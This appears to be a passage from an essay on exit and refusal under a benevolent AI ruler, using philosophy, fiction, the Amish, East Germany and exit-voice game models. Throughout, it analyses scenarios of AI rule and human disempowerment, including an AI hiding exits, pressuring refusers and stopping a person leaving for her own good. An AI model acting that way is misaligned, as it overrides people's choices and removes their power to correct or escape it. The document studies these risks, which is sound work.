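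The islands also give rebels something to lose. A man with no hope of freedom may well risk everything on an attack, but he has good reasons to put it off once he has a wife, a child and a house by the sea. Most escapees settle down. The few who don't are, almost by definition, the most determined and resourceful, and the programmers then draw them away from the islands as well by offering them a job.

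The job comes with every comfort but very little power. Only Wei may program Uni, so the programmers, despite their name, do administrative work. A rebel who wanted people to govern themselves ends up helping to run the system without being able to change it, and the island loses the person most likely to organise it into a serious rival.

Recruiting rebels is risky because it fills headquarters with people who have shown that they can break into it. Chip pretends to be won over, and even lets surgeons replace his one green eye with a brown one to convince Wei. Nine months later, while the others are welcoming a new group of attackers, he takes the attackers' explosives and destroys Uni. Still, the method had evidently worked on earlier recruits, many of whom had welcomed Chip to headquarters. The programmers would have been safer if they had left him on Majorca or killed him when he arrived.

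Uni lets people leave because it benefits when they do, whereas the Culture let the Peace Faction go at a loss to itself, and the pacifists had their own fleets. If the islands ever became a threat, nobody on them could stop Uni from closing them. This exit is still better than none for the people who get through it, and Chip and Lilac really are freer on Majorca. But their freedom, like everything else Uni provides, lasts only as long as Uni allows it.

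Levin's world fails nearly all of the six questions. There is somewhere to go, but the maps hide it and the drugs take away the wish to look. Those who get there lose almost everything they had and can't go home, and their only guarantor is the ruler they fled. Strictly speaking, this is human rule through a computer, since the computer has no apparent wishes of its own and does what Wei designed it to do. The society's benevolence is also the least sincere. Wei claims to act for humanity, but just before he dies he admits that there is "joy in having it, in controlling, in being the only one".

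A sincere AI might have built the same islands, though. If it believed that its drugs made people happy, it might think a warm island was the kindest place for the few people the drugs didn't work on, and hide the island so as not to upset everyone else. Someone living on Majorca could not tell that AI from Wei. Its good intentions might make life there more pleasant, but the islanders would have no more control over whether the arrangement continued.

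Uni could make the exit more real by printing the islands on every map and letting people visit and come back. But hardly anyone would go unless Uni first stopped the drug treatments, which keep people satisfied with whatever it provides. Once off the drugs, people could also complain, organise and demand a vote at home, and many of them might never need to leave.

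## Staying while declining the AI's advice

Levin's citizens needed a way to skip their monthly treatment more than they needed a way to leave. Refusal is the mildest way to resist an AI ruler, and it can take several forms.

Suppose an AI governs a farming district. Ines ignores its advice to grow barley and plants beans. Her neighbour Tomas goes further and declines its services, so no machine harvests his fields, treats his illnesses or teaches his children. Clara, whom the AI suspects of diverting a stream, demands that no AI decide her case, and a human judge hears it instead. European data protection law gives people a limited version of Clara's right. Since 2018 they have been able to object to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises.

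All three farmers still live under rules the AI shapes. It sets each farm's share of the water, and Ines may not get enough to grow beans. It designed the roads for driverless lorries, which makes them dangerous for Tomas and his horse. Clara's judge applies a water code the AI drafted and relies on readings from its sensors. Refusal can make life under these rules more bearable, but it doesn't give any of the three a say in them. Nor do people gain a say by telling a Culture Mind to stop listening.

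### When following works better than deciding

The usual argument against refusing is that the AI is nearly always right. This would not have persuaded the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who argued in 1970 that rational people have a duty to always act on their own moral judgement, so they should never do something merely because an authority told them to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential answer to Wolff. Raz argues that an authority should base its directives on the reasons people already have, such as Ines's reasons to feed her family and keep her soil healthy. According to his normal justification thesis, it normally has authority over her if she would follow those reasons better by treating its directives as binding than by working everything out herself.

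For Raz, a directive replaces Ines's own weighing of the reasons, at least within the authority's proper scope, because she can do worse if she gives it a lot of weight but still makes up her own mind. Suppose she has diabetes and has to choose a hundred doses of insulin. Alone she gets seventy right, and the AI gets ninety-five right. If she overrides it ten times, and it was right in nine of those cases and she was right in one, she ends up with eighty-seven correct doses instead of ninety-five.

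The scope of an authority can differ from person to person. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because she knows as much as it does. Under a superhuman AI, hardly anyone would know enough to be exempt, so Raz's thesis would seem to give the AI authority over nearly everyone about nearly everything.

Raz makes an exception for decisions where choosing for yourself is more important than choosing correctly. An AI might choose a better husband for Ines than she would, but most people think she should choose her own, even if she chooses badly. The same seems true of friends, religion and, within limits, careers. Refusing advice on such matters isn't a mistake, even if the advice is excellent.

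How much Raz's exception protects self-government depends on whether it covers common affairs as well as personal ones. A village might reasonably prefer a mediocre school it runs itself to an excellent one designed by the AI. It would have a much weaker case for designing its own dam, since a mistake could drown people downstream who had no part in the decision. The exception gives an AI a reason to leave many matters alone, but someone still has to decide which ones. If the AI decides, it could exclude almost anything by classifying it as a danger to others.

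### Estlund's question

Raz's account can seem to invite what David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, a term Rost uses against government by superintelligence. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. He denies that this knowledge puts them in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows best about an operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so a government that relies on its expertise lacks the consent that gives the doctor her right.

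Suppose one religion is true and its believers know what God wants. If knowledge were enough for authority, they would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that they have this knowledge. Estlund thinks such doubts can block the claim to rule even when the doubters are wrong. He disregards objections that rest on crazy or vicious views, such as a belief that one race should rule the others, but he thinks a justification for political authority has to be acceptable from all the remaining points of view.

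An AI might partly meet this test. If it had designed bridges for fifty years without a failure, someone who still doubted its engineering might be unreasonable. The AI would have far more trouble showing that it knows how much risk a town should accept, or what children should learn about God, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a right answer to these questions. Estlund's objection is therefore strongest where the disagreement is about values.

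The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason for being boss than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already granted, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. His defence of democracy also relies partly on its tendency to make better decisions than a coin flip. But Caplan's point matters for refusal, because a town that votes to keep the AI out bosses any member who wants it in.

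*Political Authority and Expertise* raises a different objection to rule by experts, which is that political questions are often too complex for anyone to have sufficiently robust expertise. This objection is stronger against human experts than against a superintelligence. The argument in *Authority and Expertise* applies better to machines. It holds that an expert's authority makes sense as a remedy for the subject's own unreliability, so it fails if obeying the expert exposes the subject to very similar problems. For example, if Ines can't judge farming advice, she may be no better at judging whether the AI is still honest. A long record of good harvests would reassure her, but it wouldn't help much if the AI's aims had recently changed.

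Raz and Estlund are partly answering different questions. Raz can explain why Ines would be foolish to refuse the insulin doses, while Estlund explains why her foolishness doesn't entitle the AI to make her take them. Together they support a fairly broad right to refuse, but after a few years people may still find that they would lose too much by using it.

### Why refusal may not last

The value of refusing often depends on what a person's neighbours do. Tomas can avoid the AI's clinic as long as a human doctor practises nearby. But the doctor needs patients, and each neighbour who switches to the AI makes her more likely to close her practice.

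In a made-up town of a thousand people, accepting the AI's services is worth 2 to each person, whatever the others do. Refusing is worth 5 minus 8 times the share of neighbours who accept. If nobody accepts, refusing is worth 5, and if a quarter accept, it is still worth 3. At 37.5%, refusing and accepting are equally good, and beyond that point accepting is better. When 400 people have accepted, refusing is worth only 1.8, so the rest have a reason to accept as well, and that reason gets stronger with each person who does.

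Without any threats, the town can end up with everybody accepting and getting 2, although everybody would have had 5 if they had all refused. The first 400 may have had special reasons, such as an illness the local doctor couldn't treat, or they may have taken a generous introductory offer. Raising the value of accepting from 2 to 4 would lower the tipping point from 37.5% to 12.5%. People can't easily go back one at a time, because anyone who refuses alone gets minus 3, so more than 625 people would have to quit together.

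A town can keep refusing the AI's advice if its members act together. If they agree to keep the human clinic and school, and fewer than 375 of them break the agreement, each of the others does better by continuing to refuse. Refusal by a group is closer to self-government than refusal by individuals because the group controls something they all depend on. The agreement also limits what members may do. A woman whose sick child only the AI can cure has a strong claim to break it, and forbidding her in order to preserve the clinic would ask a great deal of her.

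The result depends on the number 8, which measures how badly refusers suffer as others accept. If it were 2, refusing would be worth at least 3 no matter how many people accepted, and a single farmer could refuse for life. An AI that wanted to protect refusers could lower the number by keeping a human doctor in business or a few roads open to horses. The holdouts in *Friendship is Optimal* had no such protection.

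In a mathematical model from *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the value of a right to refuse also depends on what people get if they refuse. People in the model choose an AI to act for them and meet at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates. In one version, either person can see which AI the other has chosen and decline to play, and both then get a fallback payoff. If the fallback is worse than being exploited, nobody gains by declining, so the right to refuse changes nothing. If it is better, cooperative people can refuse to deal with users of the exploitative AI, and even selfish people may switch to the cooperative one so that others will deal with them. In some outcomes, though, selfish people keep their advantage.

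Real job applicants have less power. Several of the blind and low-vision people in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) avoided AI when applying for jobs because they would have preferred employers not to screen them with it, but employers could do so anyway. The study also warns that sighted applicants who refuse AI tools keep full access to application systems, while blind applicants may be rejecting tools that were never fully accessible to them. A count of people who refuse an AI ruler's advice could be misleading for a similar reason, because it could include people the AI had failed to serve.

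### Towns that consult machines when they choose

Ursula K. Le Guin's *Always Coming Home* (1985) is an imaginary ethnography of the Kesh, who live alongside an immensely capable machine network without letting it run their lives. They live in small towns in a valley in what was once northern California, long after industrial civilisation has collapsed. The network, called the City of Mind, consists of thousands of self-maintaining computer sites around the world. It collects knowledge, explores space and answers questions that people bring to its terminals, known as Exchanges. The Kesh consult it when they want to and otherwise mostly ignore it.

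The Kesh lose little by refusing the network's advice because they don't depend on it. They grow their own food, make their own tools and settle their own quarrels, so a family that never visits an Exchange lives much like its neighbours. The network doesn't need the Kesh or seek to govern them, so they can use it as a library. This arrangement leaves so much room for self-government largely because it isn't, strictly speaking, rule by a benevolent AI.

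A society that keeps its distance from the network can still be harmed by other people's use of it. The Condor, a warlike people to the north, use the same network to learn how to build terrible weapons. Their plans fail mainly because a damaged and depleted world can't supply what the weapons need. If it could have, the Kesh might have had to ask the network for weapons too.

Karl Schroeder's *Lady of Mazes* (2005) gives communities a stronger kind of refusal. The people of Teven Coronal, a vast artificial world, live in societies called manifolds, each built around its own values. A system of "tech locks" enforces each society's choice of technologies, so a machine that works in one manifold may stop working in the next. The premise is that technologies bring ways of life with them. A person who dislikes cars can decline to own one, but she still has to live in a town built for them unless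 the whole town does without.

The locks deal directly with the problem in the town example. The forbidden technology doesn't work in the manifold, so no member can start a slide towards accepting it. People who want it can move to another manifold, though they must also adopt a new outlook. But even the simplest manifold depends on the locks, which are a very advanced technology, because a hunting people that lives without engines cannot keep everyone else's engines out by itself. When outsiders attack and the locks start to fail, the differences between the manifolds start to disappear too.

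### What the Amish refuse

The Amish are probably the best-known real group that refuses technology together. They are a Christian group of more than 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, and their numbers have doubled about every twenty years. Each church district, typically a few dozen families, has rules about which modern inventions members may use. Many districts forbid owning a car but allow members to hire a driver, or keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a hut at the end of the lane. Before communion, usually twice a year, members affirm that they agree with the rules.

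According to most estimates, at least about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. Strictness doesn't seem to drive them away. In *An Amish Paradox* (2010), a study of the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, Charles Hurst and David McConnell found that the strictest groups kept a larger share of their children than the most permissive ones.

The Amish are good evidence that a group can refuse a technology for generations while nearly everyone else accepts it. An Amish farmer's most important neighbours are other Amish families, and almost none of them have cars. Because they also travel by buggy, his friends live close enough for him to visit that way.

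Retention is weaker evidence that members are content, because the figure includes some who stay because they love the life and some who stay because leaving would be too hard. Ending school early, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, complained that the court had considered the parents' wishes without asking most of the children concerned what they wanted. Okin's worry about girls in closed groups applies here too. In many districts the church shuns people who leave after baptism, though generally not those who leave before it.

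American law lets the Amish refuse Social Security, the national pension scheme, under certain conditions. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of certain religious groups. A member has to give up all claims to benefits, and the group must have existed since 1950 and provide for its own dependants. The exemption didn't cover employers, and in *United States v. Lee* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish carpenter had to pay the tax for his Amish workers. Congress later extended the exemption to cases like his.

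These terms are a fairly good model for refusal under an AI ruler, because refusers give up the benefits along with the duties and show that they can look after their own people. But the 1950 date rules out any community founded since then, and people who wanted to refuse an AI would presumably start their communities after it arrived.

The Amish also rely a lot on people who don't refuse. They go to modern hospitals, hire neighbours' cars and sell furniture to tourists. As land near some settlements has become expensive, many Amish have left farming for workshops and building crews, whose customers are mostly outsiders. If an AI made excellent chairs and gave them away, an Amish carpenter would lose his income even if he accepted nothing from it. He could still appeal to courts and legislators, who are human and sometimes side with him.

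### A right to an offline life

Support for a right to refuse extends well beyond unusual minorities like the Amish. In June 2023, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to their constitution, with about 94% in favour. It includes online security, protection against abuse of personal data, a right to be forgotten and a right to an offline life. In November 2024, more than 90% of voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar right.

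Hardly any of these voters live offline. Some may have been thinking of elderly parents, or of a day when they might want to deal with a person themselves. Others probably cared more about their data, since each canton put the whole package to a single vote. So the results don't show that nine in ten people would accept higher taxes to keep offices open for those who refuse to use computers.

That expense per user grows as the number of users falls. Suppose a counter with a human clerk costs 100,000 francs a year. If 10,000 people use it, it costs 10 francs a person. If only 100 still do, it costs 1,000 francs a person, and a council looking for savings will soon notice. A constitutional right helps here because the council can't simply close the counter and require the last 100 users to buy a phone. In the town example's terms, the right stops the value of refusing from falling as others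 accept.

The right to an offline life is mainly a claim on public authorities, so it does much less for someone whose bank or employer requires an app. Courts and legislators also have to work out what the right requires in practice. But the citizens of both cantons obtained it by governing themselves, and they can defend it by amending it, complaining about how officials apply it, or suing. If an AI had granted the same right, they would depend on the AI to uphold it.

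### Amodei's opt-out problem

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries about what happens to people who refuse AI when it works well. He calls this the opt-out problem and compares the refusers to the anti-vaccine and Luddite movements. He fears a feedback cycle in which those "least able to make good decisions" opt out of technologies that would help them decide better. The gap between them and everyone else would keep growing, and might create "a dystopian underclass".

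Distrust of the AI's advice could plausibly reinforce itself. Suppose a man distrusts AI advice about money and loses his savings to a fraud that the AI would have spotted. He is now probably more suspicious and less able to afford a human adviser. His children may inherit both his poverty and his suspicion, though they never refused anything themselves.

Amodei writes that coercion would be wrong, and hopes instead to improve people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He is also reassured that most people have eventually adopted new technology when the choice was individual, while collective political decisions have held back technologies such as nuclear power. The town example shows the same pattern. It should worry anyone who wants to refuse, because it suggests that people who refuse one by one tend to give in.

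Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) also uses the word "underclass", but gives a different cause. He fears that AI will take over work from the lowest ability level upwards, leaving people of lower intellectual ability unemployed or very badly paid. They would fall behind without having refused anything, so persuading people to accept AI would not be enough to prevent an underclass. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, though it doesn't discuss individual refusers. This right would be valuable, but someone like Clara could use it only by giving up her refusal. If she relied on a human lawyer against the government's AI, she would probably lose.

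Any serious attempt to close the gap between people who take the AI's advice and people who decline it could turn into pressure to take it. A government might start by offering free AI tutoring, which few people would object to. If some parents still refused and their children fell behind, the government could make child benefit depend on using the tutor, and later treat refusal as neglect. It would have a sincere reason for each step, and the case for intervening is strongest for children, who did not choose to fall behind. But parents could then refuse only if they were willing to lose their benefits and perhaps their children.

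Amodei recommends similar pressure between countries. He wants democracies to form a coalition around AI and make it "less and less attractive to be outside it", while each member state keeps full authority over its own affairs. He is writing about countries, some of them dangerous, and it would be unfair to treat this as his policy for farmers. But it illustrates how those who stay out can remain formally free while others deliberately make it harder to stay out.

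A less threatening remedy is to let people refuse some of what the AI offers and accept the rest. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, points out that someone might reasonably opt out of AI's effects on social media and opt in to its health benefits. A ruler that cared about refusers could make this easy, for instance by giving Tomas the AI's vaccines without requiring him to use its schools. It could also pay for human teachers and doctors good enough that people would fall badly behind only if they refused both.

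In comparing refusers with the Luddites, Amodei also assumes that they mainly misunderstand what they are turning down. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* describes the original Luddites as people who refused to let companies, alone or together with the government, dictate how society would use new technology. If refusers object to the same thing, better scientific education and better services will not win them over, but giving them a part in the decision might.

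People who accept the AI's advice may have problems too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about people being "puppeted" by AI systems that watch their every move and tell them exactly what to do and say, so that they lead good lives without freedom or pride in what they have done. Ines's bean crop was disappointing, but she would at least have kept some practice in making decisions. If the AI's advice ever went wrong, her neighbours might be glad that someone still remembered how to farm without it.

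## Whether the threat of leaving disciplines an AI ruler

People who refuse an AI ruler's advice still live under its rules, so they put very little pressure on it. Leaving looks like a stronger protest. The discipline claim is that a ruler that can lose its people has to keep treating them well, even if they have no vote.

The threat of leaving can discipline a ruler only if the ruler notices when people leave, loses something by it, and can tell what to change. A café owner may take months to notice that regulars have gone, and even then may not know why. An AI that ran the spaceports would know within the hour who had left, and could probably work out why. But an AI that understands people this well usually knows they are unhappy before they prepare to leave, so it learns little from their departure. Whether the threat affects such a ruler therefore depends mostly on what the ruler would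 lose.

### Hirschman's warnings

The shippers most likely to complain about the Nigerian railway were the first to leave it. Hirschman thought this could happen wherever quality declines. A firm that raises its prices loses the customers who barely thought the product worth buying, but a firm whose quality falls may lose its keenest customers, because they mind the decline most and will pay more for something better. One of his examples was a declining public school, where the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools.

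An AI might lose people in a similar order. Suppose ten million people live under an AI that wants at least a million of them to stay, because it exists to look after people and would have little to do otherwise. If it slowly takes over more of their decisions, the people who value making their own decisions will leave early. Nine million can leave before the AI loses anything it cares about. The million who remain by then will be the most contented, and therefore the least likely to threaten to leave.

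Hirschman also described a lazy monopolist, which welcomes a little competition because it would rather lose its critics than answer them. His political example was Latin America, where rulers encouraged their opponents to go into exile and neighbouring republics readily took them in. He suggested that the right of asylum there was almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". The programmers in *This Perfect Day* use their hidden islands in much the same way. A benevolent AI might encourage its critics to leave because it sincerely believes that everyone is happier when they live somewhere else, rather than out of laziness in the ordinary sense.

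### East Germany

In East Germany, exit weakened protest for decades and then helped to bring down the state. Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people fled to West Germany, from a starting population of fewer than 19 million. For most of that time, someone in East Berlin who hated the government could leave by underground train. A large uprising took place in June 1953, but many people who might have led later protests were soon living in the West.

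The Berlin Wall stopped most departures, but not all. From the 1960s on, East Germany sold more than 30,000 political prisoners to West Germany. It also got rid of some well-known critics, such as the songwriter Wolf Biermann, by refusing to let them back in. Polish and Czechoslovak dissidents had no second state that shared their language and automatically treated them as citizens, and they built stronger opposition movements at home.

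Hungary began dismantling its border fence with Austria in May 1989, and in September it let East Germans cross freely. About 340,000 people left East Germany that year, roughly 2% of the population. This time protest grew as well, from about 70,000 marchers in Leipzig on 9 October to about 300,000 two weeks later. The Wall opened on 9 November, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

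Hirschman (1993) revised his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. He had treated emigration and protest mainly as alternatives, but in East Germany in 1989 they reinforced each other. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists told him in 1992 that the second chant could mean that the demonstrators were staying although they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them.

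Two explanations of why exit helped protest are plausible. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point. When your dentist and the family upstairs disappear in the same summer, you learn that you aren't the only one who is unhappy. The other explanation is that the government needed the people who were leaving. In early October the party newspaper told readers to shed no tears for them, but hospitals were already short of doctors and nurses.

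Under an AI ruler, departures could still show the people who stay that others are unhappy, but those people would need some way to put pressure on the ruler. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen, and nobody could be sure they would fire on their neighbours if ordered to. An AI with robot police could be sure its orders would be followed, and it could staff the hospitals itself. East Germany is also only one case, and it helped the protesters that the Soviet Union, which had sent tanks in 1953, did not do so in 1989.

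### A citizen and a government

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) makes the role of need precise with a game between a government and one citizen. Before the game begins, the government has taken something worth 1 from her, such as money or a right. She can leave, accept the loss in silence, or complain. If she complains, the government either gives the thing back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she can leave or stay.

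The citizen's payoff is E if she leaves and 0 if she accepts the loss. Complaining reduces her payoff by c, which could represent an afternoon at a meeting or ten years in prison. Keeping her is worth L to the government, because she pays taxes, works or supports it.

| What happens | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
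| She complains and it gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, it ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, it ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

If the government ignores her complaint, she will leave only if E is above 0. If E is 0 or less, the government knows she will stay whatever it does, so it keeps what it took and never gives way. If E is above 0, refusing means losing her, so the government must choose between the 1 it took and the L she is worth to it. It gives way only if L is more than 1.

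Suppose E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. The government gets 1.5 by giving way and 1 by refusing, so it would give way. The citizen gets 0.8 by complaining, 0.3 by leaving at once and nothing by keeping quiet, so she complains and wins. In a longer version of the game, the government foresees this and doesn't take the thing from her.

If the ruler is an AI that hardly needs people, so that L is 0.1, it gets 1 by refusing and only 0.1 by giving way. The citizen knows that complaining first would leave her with 0.1 (0.3 minus 0.2), so she leaves without complaining and gets 0.3. Leaving is as easy and attractive for her as before, but it no longer affects the policy. Raising E to 0.7 would give her a better life elsewhere but would not change the policy for those who stay.

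Clark and colleagues conclude that people can influence a government only if they can credibly threaten to leave and the government depends on them. Most observers had thought East Germany stable and fairly independent of its citizens, but in their reading, its reaction once citizens could leave in 1989 showed how much it had depended on them.

In the game, silence is also hard to interpret. If nobody complains about an AI ruler, people may be content, they may know it would ignore them, or they may be so valuable to it that it never acts against their interests. Clark and colleagues illustrate the last case with the Wallenbergs, a rich Swedish family who reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

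People who can't leave can sometimes bluff that they will. If a government needs someone's support and can't tell whether she would leave, it may give way to be safe. This helps the weak against human governments, which know little about most people. An AI that knew her savings, her friends and her fear of flying could probably tell when she was bluffing.

### Can the ruler give way a little?

In that game, the ruler returns either everything or nothing. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) allows partial concessions, and its result is somewhat more hopeful. The people and the ruler divide something worth 1 between them. Suppose life outside is worth 0.3 to the people, and the ruler would have 0.2 left if they went. If they haven't organised, the ruler offers them 0.3, just enough to keep them. If they organise, they bargain with the ruler and split the 0.5 gained by staying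 together equally, so they end up with 0.55. They are better off organising if doing so uses up less than 0.25.

If life outside improves to 0.5, the ruler has to offer at least that much even to people who haven't organised. Organised people would get 0.65, which is only 0.15 more, so fewer groups will find it worth organising. In Gehlbach's model, exit can therefore discourage people from organising but strengthen their voice once they have. The model also suggests why dictators suppress protest more consistently than emigration, since letting people leave means offering more to those who stay but makes them less likely to organise.

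Bargaining gains people little when the AI does nearly as well without them. If the AI would keep 0.65 after they left, and life outside is worth 0.3 to them, organised people would get 0.325 instead of 0.3. Being able to leave still sets a minimum for how the ruler treats them, but only while both sides gain from their staying. If the AI would keep more than 0.7 on its own, it would let them go.

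Leonard Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that such models neglect how people start to organise. His example is a dictator who wonders whether he can raise water fees fivefold. People can't do without water, and if they can't move away either, they are much more likely to protest together. A sensible dictator raises the fees gradually and backs down when he sees people organising. Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible, and worst in between, when people neither leave nor speak up.

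People who can't leave a society may still have some power over its ruler, because they can protest or revolt. This helps them less under an AI, which wouldn't need a protest to learn that people were thirsty and would have little reason to fear a revolt. Being able to leave only with great difficulty may also be a problem. Many people in imagined AI societies could leave only by giving up their friends, their safety and most of their comforts. That may be too much for them to give up, yet the possibility of leaving might still keep them from organising.

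### Adding benevolence

The governments in these models don't care how their citizens fare, whereas a benevolent AI does. Clark and colleagues do not cover this case, so the following extension of their game is this report's own. Suppose the ruler adds the citizen's payoff, multiplied by a weight b, to its own. A ruler with b = 0 is as selfish as before, and one with b = 1 values a gain to the citizen as much as an equal gain to itself.

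Once she has complained, the cost of complaining is the same whatever the ruler does, so it drops out of the comparison:

- If she has no credible way out, the ruler gets L + b by giving way and 1 + L by refusing. It gives way if b is more than 1.
- If she has one, it gets L + b by giving way and 1 + bE by refusing, because she then leaves and is better off for it. It gives way if b is more than (1 − L)/(1 − E), provided E is less than 1.

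For the AI that hardly needs people, with L at 0.1 and E at 0.3, the second threshold is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.29. This is higher than 1, so being able to leave makes the AI less likely to give way. Suppose b is 1.1. The AI gets 1.2 by giving way, whether or not the citizen can leave. If she cannot leave, it gets 1.1 by refusing, so it gives way. If she can, it gets 1.33 by refusing, so it refuses and lets her go.

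It is odd but not unreasonable for a ruler that cares about people and doesn't need them to be more willing to disappoint those who can leave. A kind transport planner might similarly keep a bus running to a village with no other way into town, but cancel it in a village with a railway station, because it is less cruel to disappoint people who have a decent alternative.

In general, being able to leave makes the ruler more responsive only if L is greater than E, meaning that the ruler loses more from her departure than she gains from it. This might be true of an AI that enjoyed human company. If L were 0.5 and E still 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 0.71. Exit would then change the decision only of a ruler whose b lay between 0.71 and 1, since a kinder ruler would give way even without the threat and a less kind one would refuse despite it. But even a sociable AI may not mind losing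 any particular person if it has billions of others to talk to.

It also matters what the ruler gains by refusing. A human government may want the money for itself, but an AI without appetites would more likely want it for other people. If a citizen demands that it move a dam away from her favourite valley, refusing may keep a thousand houses downstream dry. Clark and colleagues point out that a government giving way is not inherently good, since some demands come from people who want an unfair advantage. A benevolent AI that responded to threats of leaving would favour those who could afford to leave, and might harm their neighbours.

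### When the ruler disagrees about her good

So far the ruler has valued the citizen's life exactly as she does. But the humanoids cared about people and still took away their needles and footballs, because the humanoids had their own idea of what was good for people. Suppose a climber wants the AI to call off the drone that follows her up every cliff. Being rid of the drone is worth 1 to her, but the AI thinks she would be worse off by 0.5. If she can't leave, the AI will never agree, and the more it cares about her, the more firmly it will refuse.

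If she can leave, the AI may have a reason to compromise. Suppose it thinks life outside would be terrible for her, worth −2, while she values it at 0.3. With b at 1 and L at 0.1, the AI gets −0.4 by calling off the drone and −1 by letting her go, so it calls off the drone. Her threat works much like a hunger strike on worried parents. In this case, the threat of leaving disciplines an AI that hardly needs anybody, because the AI cares about her and thinks leaving would be much worse for her than she does.

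The AI could also prevent the climber from leaving. It values keeping her at home with the drone at 1.1, more than either alternative. So the ruler most likely to give way to a threat of leaving also has the strongest reason to stop people from leaving. Her threat depends on someone who can guarantee her exit. Without such a guarantor, she has to hope that the AI treats her right to leave as a rule it may not break, even for her own good.

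### States that stop needing their citizens

Much of the worry about L comes from thinking about actual governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave states reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order. If AI gradually takes over the work, the policing and much of the administration, these reasons weaken, even if no AI plots against anyone. Elections might continue, but a government could more easily ignore the result or roll back people's rights.

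Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and therefore depend less on taxing their people. They also see a problem with the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. People won't starve, but they will depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

The same change would weaken the threat to leave. Hirschman noted in his 1978 essay on exit and the state that the wealthy became able to make this threat in the eighteenth century because more of their property was movable. Adam Smith wrote that the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world", who could take his money elsewhere if a country taxed him too heavily. Rulers minded his leaving because the money went with him. Someone who lives on a state income has no fortune to take with her. If she leaves, she loses her income and the state no longer has to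 pay it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines still needed human engineers, the engineers would keep some leverage. This is a fair point about the transition to AI rule, but it doesn't help the citizens of a society that a superintelligence already runs, because that progress has already happened.

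The comparison with oil states supports a more hopeful view. Clark and colleagues argue that oil money makes it harder for democracy to emerge but need not harm an existing one. Norway, Canada and Britain had strong institutions before the oil money came, and they kept them. Democracies might survive AI wealth for the same reason. But Norway still needed Norwegians to teach, judge, police and pay taxes, whereas an advanced AI could do the work and create the wealth itself.

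Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that treated people well largely because they had to. Another reply is that an AI that really cares about people would treat them well even if it didn't depend on them. In the extended game, such a ruler has a high b and a low L. Its citizens may live very well, but if b is lower than they thought, or falls later, their leaving won't correct it.

The threat of leaving may therefore be most useful early on, while the ruler still needs people. Clark and colleagues suggest that some rulers accepted parliaments because their promises were otherwise not credible. Merchants who could move their money would invest only if they expected to be safe later, when the king might need them less. Similarly, the engineers who keep an AI's power stations running in its first ten years could demand a human veto over its laws in return for staying. Twenty years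 later, when robots ran the power stations, the engineers would have nothing to bargain with. The veto would then have to survive without their threat to leave, which is easier if people also control something the AI can't work around.

### Rival AIs

Those who think the threat of leaving would discipline an AI ruler can reply that there might be several such rulers, and that each would have to treat people well or lose them to the others. Human rulers have competed for people before. After France outlawed Protestantism in 1685, Brandenburg's ruler invited in about 20,000 French Protestants and gave them tax exemptions, because war had emptied his towns and he wanted skilled craftsmen.

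Rival AIs would make leaving more attractive by giving people somewhere comfortable to go, which raises E in the game. But a ruler will change its policy only if it loses something when people leave. Brandenburg wanted people because they were productive, whereas two AIs might compete for energy, metal and computing power instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push them towards relying on AI, because those that insist on human officials and soldiers will fall behind. Similarly, an AI that supports a large human population might fall behind a more ruthless rival that doesn't.

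Competition for residents would help if residents brought an AI something it wanted. A treaty could, for example, divide new energy supplies among the AIs according to how many people freely chose to live under each. If a resident brought in energy worth 1.2, L would rise from 0.1 to 1.3, and even a completely selfish AI would give way to her. But someone would have to enforce the treaty and check that the AIs weren't raising large populations of people who never wanted to leave. The AIs might also agree not to accept one another's dissenters, as employers sometimes agree not to hire each other's staff.

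### An AI that cares about its reputation

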